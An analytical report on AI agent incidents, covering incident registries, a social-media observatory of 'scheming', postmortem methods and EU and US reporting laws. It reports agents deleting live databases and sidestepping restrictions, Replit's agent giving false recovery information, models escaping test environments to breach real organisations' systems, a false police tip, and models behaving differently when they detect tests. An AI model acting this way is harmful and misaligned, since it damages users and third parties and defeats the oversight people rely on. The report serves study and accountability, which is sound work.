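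*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some took a growing share of the coverage while others shrank or fluctuated. A theme can lose coverage because the harm has become rarer or because journalists have lost interest. The OECD also notes on the monitor's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This decline is reassuring only if AI news grows at the same pace as the use of AI.

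Missing information about causes is probably the biggest obstacle to using these archives to judge whether a failure was a one-off. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 188 of more than 750 incidents then had labels from a scheme for analysing technical causes, and that reports of similar accidents often lack the technical details that would distinguish one from another. Language models could speed up the labelling, but they can't extract a cause that the journalist never learned. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses them to classify the database's reports, and a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers.

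### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues completed in September 2026, is closer to what someone investigating deleted databases would want. They searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press, and found 602 candidate incidents. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, each with a link and a word-for-word quotation supporting it. They set aside another 52 leads that they could not support this way.

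One person assigned or settled the labels, and another checked every record. The checker could see the existing labels, so the check would catch slips but gives little evidence of whether two people working separately would have agreed.

Each record has a label for how the event came to light and another for whether anybody suffered a real consequence.

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
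|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that somebody found and disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| **Total** | **487** | **184** |

In the registry, 38% of records involve real harm, but this figure mostly reflects how much security research the registry contains. Without the disclosures and demonstrations, it would be 89%. The share would therefore rise if security researchers submitted fewer records, even if agents were no more dangerous.

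A single prolific source can noticeably change the share of records that involve real harm. Kumar and colleagues did much of their analysis on 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, and 24% of those involve real harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336, none of them with real harm. The share rises to 31% without that site and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

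The deletions at Replit and elsewhere belong with the 92 failures that had no attacker. The registry also covers robots and other physical machines that do not use generative AI, and subtracting one group of records from another suggests that these machines account for 44 of the 92. In another ten, the AI did not take the harmful action itself. This leaves 38 cases in which a generative AI system acted and no attacker was involved, and 34 of those caused real harm.

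Thirty-four cases is still a lot to blame on one careless customer, and that count is a minimum. Cyera, a data-security company, has counted 188 cases with no attacker. Its count deserves some caution because Cyera benefits if companies worry about their data, and its definition may differ. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their employer also sells security products for agents.

The registry is less useful for judging whether the causes were local. Kumar and colleagues wanted to record what each agent's tools could access, but that information is missing from all 487 records. For 390 records, the sources contain no information about how any safeguard performed. Readers therefore cannot use the registry to find out whether all 34 harmful failures involved excessive permissions, as Amazon said the Kiro outage did.

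Incident records expose a gap in how researchers test agents. Kumar and colleagues compared theirs with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases made by combining 17 tools a user might need with 62 attacks. In every case, an attacker has hidden an instruction in the material the agent reads. An agent could therefore get a perfect score and still wipe a production database while tidying up a test one. Kumar and colleagues suggest tests that instead vary the workload, the permissions, the state of the system and the means of recovery. InjecAgent was designed to study attacks, so the omission isn't a fault, but a company that relied on this test alone would have no evidence about accidental deletions.

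### Why greater autonomy looks so dangerous

Among the registry's 336 records of generative systems that acted, real harm is far more common when the system worked more independently, but this pattern is mostly an illusion.

| How independently the system acted | Records | Attacks and failures in real use | Records with real harm | Share with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 | 7 | 8% |
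| Needed approval for important steps | 25 | 2 | 2 | 8% |
| Partly autonomous | 169 | 52 | 40 | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 | 32 | 54% |

The nearly sevenfold difference in harm in the last column is better explained by the types of records, shown in the third column, than by full autonomy. More than half of the records about fully autonomous systems come from attacks or failures in real use, compared with only seven of the 83 records about assistants. The other 76 are disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never involve harm, whatever kind of system they concern.

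The pattern largely disappears when one compares records with the same kind of source. Among failures with no attacker, harm followed in all four records about assistants, 16 of the 17 about partly autonomous systems and 13 of the 16 about fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, and got 42% for assistants, 41% for systems that needed approval, 34% for partly autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. The figure for systems that needed approval is especially unreliable because it depends heavily on one or two records.

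An agent that works alone for hours may well fail more often than one that stops to ask. The registry can't show whether it does, because it doesn't record the hours in which nothing went wrong.

### Counting complaints on X

News archives miss most failures that never become stories, so researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for them on social media. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts in which users shared a screenshot or link showing an AI misbehaving. They were interested in "scheming", when an AI covertly pursues a goal its user did not intend, but they also counted milder behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project, which is now known as the Loss of Control Observatory.

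| Stage, October 2025 to March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick check by a cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The stronger model's scores matched human judgement fairly well. Two experts scored 52 posts, and the model's scores were closer to their consensus than the experts' scores were to each other. The model also had instructions to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors.

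The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. To check whether people were simply talking more about misbehaving AI, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this rise with two others. Posts that passed the quick check grew 1.7-fold, and posts that expressed a negative reaction to AI grew 1.3-fold. Incidents also rose from about 0.2% to 0.6% of the posts that passed the check, a share that should have stayed steady if more talk were the whole explanation.

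The comparison accounts reasonably well for increased discussion, but it does not measure how much people used AI agents. Several new coding models came out during those five months, as did OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents. Heavier use alone could therefore explain the rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this and add that users may have become more inclined to post good evidence.

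Better evidence in posts could have had a large effect on the count, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion. A post with an incomplete screenshot might score 4 and be excluded. If users learned to show the whole exchange, many such posts would reach 5.

Some of the incidents also look like ordinary mistakes. The examples of harm include the Kiro outage and what is apparently the deletion of Alexey Grigorev's course platform. Grigorev's agent announced and explained the command before running it, so its action was hardly covert. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that poor understanding of instructions or consequences might explain the deletions better than scheming. The 698 incidents may therefore not all be attempts by an AI to deceive its user, though the explanation hardly matters for counting how often agents destroy data.

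The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) puts the total for the year so far at more than 1,600.

These figures suggest a less steady trend than the headlines do. The Observatory found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. If June's total was a little over half of July's, the count must have roughly halved between March and June before it recovered. The method may have changed, so the months might not be comparable. But if they are, the count fell and rose too quickly for steadily worsening model behaviour to be the main cause. A popular new product, or a viral post that prompts others to share their own stories, could cause swings that large.

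Archives also count incidents differently, so their totals are hard to compare. The OECD's monitor picked up the news coverage of the July figure and filed all 300 or so cases as one incident, in *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*.

### What surveys suggest about unreported failures

Surveys reach organisations that would never post about a failure. In 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found that about 65% of organisations had experienced an incident related to AI agents. If that held for just 1,000 organisations, about 650 would have had an incident, more than all the records since 2022 that Kumar and colleagues found worldwide. Unless the survey is badly wrong, most incidents never reach a public registry.

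A survey's figure for incidents involving AI agents could be wrong by quite a lot. It depends on what respondents counted as an incident, since an agent that sends a file to the wrong colleague and one that wipes a database could both qualify. Organisations that have had trouble with agents may also be more eager to answer questions about them.

Even if it is accurate, the figure does not mean that agents fail often. If each organisation ran 10,000 sessions a year and one session in 10,000 went wrong, the share with at least one incident would be:

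1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A finding that sounds alarming may be consistent with agents that work in 9,999 of 10,000 sessions. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens in the one session that fails.

The companies that develop the models also know about many more episodes than the public does. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, summarises a September report by the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved unexpectedly. Many may have been harmless, and some may have happened in tests, but no public registry of agent failures lists nearly as many. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that companies currently decide for themselves what to report after such events, when and how.

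American opinion polls in autumn 2026 found widespread concern about AI. This is consistent with experiments in which people who read about one algorithm failing expected others to fail too, but not with the idea that people dismiss every AI failure as bad luck.

People can worry about AI in general without taking precautions. A developer might tell a pollster that AI is dangerous and still keep an administrator's password in a file. A more useful poll would ask people who run agents whether they had heard of an agent deleting data elsewhere, and whether they had since changed any permissions or tested a backup. If most had heard of a deletion but few had acted, that would be much better evidence of complacency than general attitudes to AI.

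### Where exposure figures could come from

Registries count failures and surveys count organisations that have had one, but neither records how many sessions went well. Some of that information exists, mostly inside companies.

Mengesha and colleagues show how much researchers can estimate from published figures. To study chatbots and self-harm, they took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and combined it with estimates of how many Americans used chatbots. They also used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the replies were inadequate.

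| United States | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Estimated conversations with an inadequate reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Estimated share with an inadequate reply | 60% | 33% | Fell by almost half |

On these estimates, the average conversation became safer, but total harm still grew because people used chatbots more. Someone who looked only at the database would think that chatbots had become much more dangerous. The estimates are rough, since they assume that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty, they put the chance that use had risen while the rate of harm fell at about 59%. They gave a 10% chance that the rate had risen and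 a 32% chance that the evidence could not show which had happened.

No company appears to publish comparable figures for coding agents. The nearest substitutes count tools instead of sessions. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite the AI Security Institute's analysis of 177,000 agent tools and write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of such tools by early 2026. They add that half of the downloaded tools were designed to work in unconstrained environments. A rise in downloads would suggest that exposure was growing, but download counts don't show how much people use a tool or whether it has access to live data.

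Developers can also measure a failure rate directly by giving a model many test tasks and counting how often it does something destructive without permission. Such rates exist for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example. This kind of test includes the runs in which nothing went wrong, so it avoids the main weakness of a registry. As with replays of a single failure, though, the rate in real use also depends on how common the tested situations are, and testers have good reason to choose risky ones:

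failures per session = share of sessions with a similar situation × failure rate in the test

Suppose a model destroys data in 2% of test runs. If one real session in 100 involves a similar situation, about one session in 5,000 will end in a loss. If only one in 10,000 does, about one in 500,000 will. The same test result could therefore justify serious concern or very little, depending on how often the situation arises in real use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also note that a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

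Test rates are more useful for comparing models. If one model destroys data five times as often as another on the same tasks, it will probably destroy data more often in real use too, though nobody can say exactly how much more. Repeating the tests after an update would also help distinguish a change in the model from a change in how many people use it, which neither the news archives nor the Observatory can do.

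The best source would be logs of real sessions, but different companies hold different parts of them. The company that makes an agent can often count its sessions and deletion commands, but may not know whether the user wanted the data deleted. A hosting company such as Railway or AWS knows which deletions customers asked it to reverse, but may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent sent the command. If every request from an agent were labeled as such, a hosting company could work out how many of every 1,000 deletions customers asked it to reverse, for agents and for people separately. Amazon could have used that comparison when it said that AI's part in the Kiro outage was a coincidence.

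## What a postmortem adds to an account of one failure

After a service fails, engineers at many software companies use the logs to write a postmortem, as GitLab did in 2017. A good postmortem explains why the damaging command was possible and why it seemed sensible at the time, which helps outsiders judge whether the same thing could happen to them.

### Looking past the last person to act

A typical postmortem begins with a timeline of what happened and what people knew at each point, taken from logs where possible because memories are unreliable. Engineers then list the contributing causes, usually several, because naming a single "root cause" would hide the others. They also record what limited the damage, including luck, such as the copy of GitLab's database that an engineer happened to have made that day. The postmortem ends with a list of changes, each with a named owner because unassigned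 work rarely gets done.

Many companies call their postmortems blameless. The writers assume that whoever made the mistake acted sensibly on the information available, and they look for what made the mistake easy to make. This is close to James Reason's system approach and, like the immunity for pilots who report to NASA, it encourages candour. Someone must still be responsible for each repair.

Investigators have less reason to look past the last actor in a failure when that actor is an AI agent, because the agent's behaviour could be the cause most widely shared with other failures. They would miss this cause if they took the agent's mistake as a given and went straight to permissions and backups. They can study what the model did without blaming it.

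### A framework for agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to analyse the causes of agent failures. It draws on methods that aviation investigators use to trace an accident from an unsafe act back to the conditions, supervision and organisation behind it. It divides causes into three classes. The examples in the table are invented.

| Class of cause | What it covers | Example |
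|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, the scaffolding | Training rewarded finishing a job more than stopping to ask |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | The agent's login can delete live data |
| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or carrying out an action | The agent treats the live database as a test copy |

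Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean visible flaws in what an agent does, without assuming that it thinks as a person does. These errors come immediately before the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. Distinguishing between the two kinds of factors helps in deciding whether a failure was a one-off. System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent, so they can cause a class of incidents. Contextual factors belong to a particular deployment, although many deployments may share them.

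Investigators need three kinds of information to work out which causes applied. The first is activity logs of everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including the model's written reasoning. The second is system documentation that covers the exact version of the model, how the developer trained it and what changed recently. The third is which tools the agent had, what those tools allowed it to do and what errors they returned.

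Users know which accounts and permissions they gave the agent, and they can often see the commands it ran. Normally, only the developer has the training records, the history of changes and the full system access needed for reruns. The model's complete reasoning may also be available only to the developer. Ezell and colleagues write that developers have "poor incentives" to share some of what they find.

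Logs also expire. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. An investigator who starts two months after a deletion may find no record of what the agent did.

Even a developer with all this information may struggle to find the cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together.

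### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev's account of losing his course platform contains most of what a postmortem should. His post, published as alexeyondata, says he started moving another website to AWS at about 10 pm on 26 February, using the Terraform set-up that already ran the platform. Terraform's state file, its record of what exists, was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to build them again. Grigorev noticed a suspiciously long list of new resources and cancelled the job, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

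The agent began deleting the duplicates directly through AWS. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file to his new computer and pointed the agent to it, intending it for comparison. He did not notice when the agent replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then ran Terraform's destroy command. The old file listed the course platform, so Terraform destroyed the platform.

Fortune (2026) gave the root cause as "a small setup mistake on a new laptop". That mistake explains the duplicates that needed cleaning up, but the platform was lost only after the missing old file arrived. Without that file, the same command would probably have removed only the duplicates.

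AWS still held a snapshot, which limited the damage. Grigorev learned of it at about half past midnight, after upgrading to an AWS support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

The table applies the framework to his account. The classifications are one possible interpretation of the account, and the last column is partly a judgement about how common each condition is.

| Contributing cause | Class | Who else might share it |
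|---|---|---|
| Two websites used one Terraform set-up, saving $5–10 a month | Contextual | Anyone who combines projects to save money |
| The state file was on one computer | Contextual | Anyone who stores it that way |
| The agent could run destructive commands itself | Contextual | Anyone who gives an agent the same freedom |
| Deleting the database also deleted its automated backups | Contextual | Customers with similar backup settings |
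| The agent replaced the current state file with the old one | Cognitive | Possibly anyone using the same model |
| The agent switched to a broader command without checking what it covered | Cognitive | Possibly anyone using the same model |

Moving to a new computer without the state file was the cause most specific to Grigorev's situation. The others could easily recur elsewhere, and inexperience doesn't explain them well, since Grigorev told Rootly in *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches Terraform.

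He blames himself in the post, writing "This incident was my fault", but most of his remedies would suit a blameless postmortem. He added backups that Terraform does not control, protection against deletion in both Terraform and AWS, and a daily test that restores the database and checks that it works. He also moved the state file to shared storage and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

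Grigorev had to make all of these changes himself. He could not assign Anthropic to find out why its agent had swapped the files. His platform is now much safer, but other Claude Code users got only a warning, if they read his post.

The account also leaves the model's part in the failure unclear. Before running the destroy command, the agent wrote that it couldn't finish the job the other way and that Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". As with Replit's agent, the stated reason may not be the real one. The post does not give the model version or include the full log, and even a complete log would not show how often the model makes mistakes like switching to Terraform here.

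Developers can test for such habits. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic tested how often its models took destructive actions in Claude Code settings. The rate was 40–48% for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, and 18–25% for the newer Mythos Preview. Anthropic supplied the opening part of the model's output, so the figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. They do suggest that the tendency varies between models, which a user can't learn from seeing one deletion.

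### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed, so these failures might have stayed hidden if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

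But Anthropic also listed ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, much like the managers who told themselves that a fire elsewhere did not apply to them. It had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test) than to a failure of alignment, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It invoked "blameless postmortem culture" and promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

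In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic changed its explanation.

| | July account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found | Three | Four |
| Main cause | A misconfigured test | A misconfigured test and misaligned behaviour |
| Why models treated real systems as simulated | They had been misled, "arguably reasonably" | Their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion |
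| The one model that stopped | A possible sign that newer models behave better | Possibly luck |

Anthropic changed its mind partly because it reran the models from points within the original runs, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

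The reruns also undermined the most encouraging finding of the July report. An internal research model had stopped on its own after recognising that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it carried on. Anthropic had read too much into one good outcome, a mistake that newspaper readers can also make with a bad one.

Anthropic had treated what the models wrote as evidence of what they believed, and conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims". Asking the models afterwards was not much more reliable, because Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers and admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its reply. A blameless interview may make an engineer more candid, but investigators can't assume it will do the same for a model.

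Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, so the faulty test setup was one cause. But the models also contributed through biased reasoning and what Anthropic calls recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Fixing the test environment would not remove those tendencies.

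A separate case helps distinguish the two causes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during a test, so a misconfigured connection was not the cause. The model still went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

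Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Similar events have now happened at four developers, so it is hard to put any one event down to one company's bad luck. The developers may, however, share weak testing practices as well as similar model behaviour.

These incidents are less informative about everyday use because they took place in tests where the models' task was to attack something, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards its released products normally have. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. It also could not find a single cause in its training, although biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models.

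### A false tip to the police

Some of the failures Anthropic disclosed in October came from more ordinary tasks. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

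Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic knew about the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. The police could hardly have found out sooner, since they had no reason to connect one spam message with an AI company's test, and only Anthropic had the log that linked them.

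Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the October cases by what the model did rather than by website. Anthropic describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude, when it cannot complete a task, works around a restriction instead of stopping. No single affected organisation could have identified this pattern from its own postmortem.

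Two of the deletions may also fit it, since Grigorev's agent switched to a broader command when it got stuck and the PocketOS agent looked for another credential. The resemblance does not prove a common cause, but it gives Anthropic something specific to test.

Anthropic addressed both kinds of cause. It cut off live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*) and began to modify its training to make such behaviour less likely. Cutting off web access protects outsiders during Anthropic's own tests, but only changes to the model or its safeguards could help customers who need an agent with access to real systems.

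### Who should investigate

The people who know most about a failure usually stand to gain or lose from how others explain it. Amazon's edited briefing document may be an example. Grigorev had little to gain by blaming himself, which makes his account more believable, but taking all the blame also drew attention away from the agent.

Anthropic's July explanation was relatively favourable to its models, which are its product. The company attributes the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly, and it did publish within ten days of starting its search. Its September report deserves more trust on this point because it was less favourable to the company. Readers still depend on Anthropic for much of the evidence. In October it withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons,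 but without the names it is harder for others to check its judgement that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

Outside investigators can challenge a developer's interpretation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. Better training should make failures rarer in real use, but customers may see little improvement if the models only behave better when they detect a test.

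AISI has its own interest in how the failure is explained, since it ran the test and had allowed the model onto the internet. Stressing the model's behaviour would make AISI look less careless. AISI (2026) acknowledges its own part, writing that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected", and it has since tightened its security. Its findings and Anthropic's are more convincing together because different conclusions would embarrass each organisation.

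Independent investigators can do little without access. With only a company's published account, they can question its logic but cannot rerun the model or look for cases the company missed. Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to investigate, and that confidential data limits who can check their work. Unless the law requires more access, the developer decides who can investigate and what they can see.

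Anthropic signed an agreement on its test incidents with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement gave METR wide access to transcripts and let employees share confidential information with it, initially for eight weeks. Before METR had investigated anything, Anthropic found the fourth incident while assembling transcripts to hand over, in a set that its July search had missed.

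## Which failures the reporting rules catch, and what a fuller system would need

Most of the people who lost databases disclosed it voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its test incidents. Some laws now require AI developers to report serious failures, but the threshold is so high that the deletions at Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club probably would not have met it.

### The legal definitions

Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results, which Sidhu and colleagues quote:

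- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out the main reporting duty, which covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. The provider, normally the company that developed the system, must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later study of the causes.

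That duty has had little effect so far. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A separate duty in Article 55 already applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it does not apply to the organisations that use those models.

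The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), resulting in death or bodily injury
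- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

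The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the Act's reporting deadline as 72 hours. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
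|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The provider, to a national market surveillance authority | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 if someone died; 2 for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | Requirements for high-risk systems postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's developer, to the EU's AI Office | Depends on severity, under a code of practice | In force |
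| California, SB 53 | The frontier model's developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The frontier model's developer, to the state | 72 hours | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### A wiped database under each law

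Suppose the online bookshop from the first section sells to customers in Europe and California. Its coding agent, which runs on a frontier model, deletes the order records, and this costs the shop $50,000. In a second version, the owner restores the records from a backup before losing any sales.

| Rule | Records permanently lost | Records restored |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No report, because the agent is not a high-risk system | No report |
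| EU, general-purpose models | Probably no report; the model's developer would have to report a loss large enough to be "serious harm to property" | No report |
| California and New York | No report, because the loss is far below $1 billion and nobody was hurt | No report |

Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, whether a deletion must be reported depends on what the AI is for. If a high-risk system that helps run a power grid deleted essential data and caused a serious and irreversible disruption, the two-day limit could apply. According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider would have to report it, or the power company would if it could not get an answer from the provider within 24 hours. But under draft guidance described by the law firm Latham & Watkins, sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules would use the AI Act's procedure only for violations of fundamental rights.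 The report on the power grid might therefore go to an official who handles power failures and not to one who compares AI systems. Similarly, EU data protection law may require the bookshop to report the loss of customers' personal data, but that report goes to a privacy regulator and need not identify the model.

In California, the bookshop's data would count as property, because SB 53 includes intangible property. An agent that ignored its user's instructions might also count as evading the user's control. But $50,000 is far below the law's $1 billion threshold. Replit's agent gave its user false information about recovering the data, but that would not qualify either, because the law covers only deception of the model's developer.

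The requirement that the damage come from a single incident matters most for failures that recur. If 30,000 bookshops each lost $50,000 in this way, the total would be $1.5 billion, but nobody would have to report the losses if officials treated them as separate incidents. Officials might reasonably treat the losses as one incident if a single faulty update had caused them all on the same day. SB 53 does not define where an incident begins and ends.

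Whether a company reports a failure can also depend on how it explains the failure. The EU's duty to report depends on a causal link to the AI system, and California excludes harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not "materially contribute". A company that sincerely blames a password that gave too much access could conclude that it has nothing to report, even if the same model has done the same thing elsewhere.

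### What happened after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a much more serious failure. California's officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. It also notified the EU's authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) by GovAI, a research organisation. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

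In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Its proposed trigger is conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and "compromise the third party’s confidential information" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This would cover the Hugging Face breach but probably not the deletion at PocketOS, where the agent destroyed data without exposing it.

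California's attorney general used subpoenas to seek more information about such incidents, and on 16 November he sued OpenAI. He alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. The attorney general is suing mainly under the state's unfair competition law, and seeks civil penalties and a court order against the alleged practices. Two days later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include expanded incident reporting but are not yet law.

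The reports that developers file under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. Officials can share them with the legislature and the governor, but trade secrets may be removed first, according to CalMatters (2025). The public will have to rely on an annual summary with anonymised totals. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027 and lists none filed so far. The European Commission does not appear to have published a summary of the reports it receives about general-purpose models.

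### The case for a high threshold

A lower threshold would take up more of companies' and regulators' time. Suppose coding agents run 10 million sessions a day and a safeguard blocks an unwanted deletion in one session out of 10,000. A duty to report every blocked attempt would produce 1,000 reports a day, about three times as many as NASA's aviation system receives. Officials could easily miss an important report among that many. Sidhu and colleagues say this burden is especially heavy if people have to review each report by hand.

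The burden of reporting would fall most heavily on small companies. The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", although it also acknowledged that their models might become dangerous later. There are also good reasons to keep incident details confidential. A detailed account of how an agent got past a safeguard could help an attacker do the same, and the account may contain a customer's private data.

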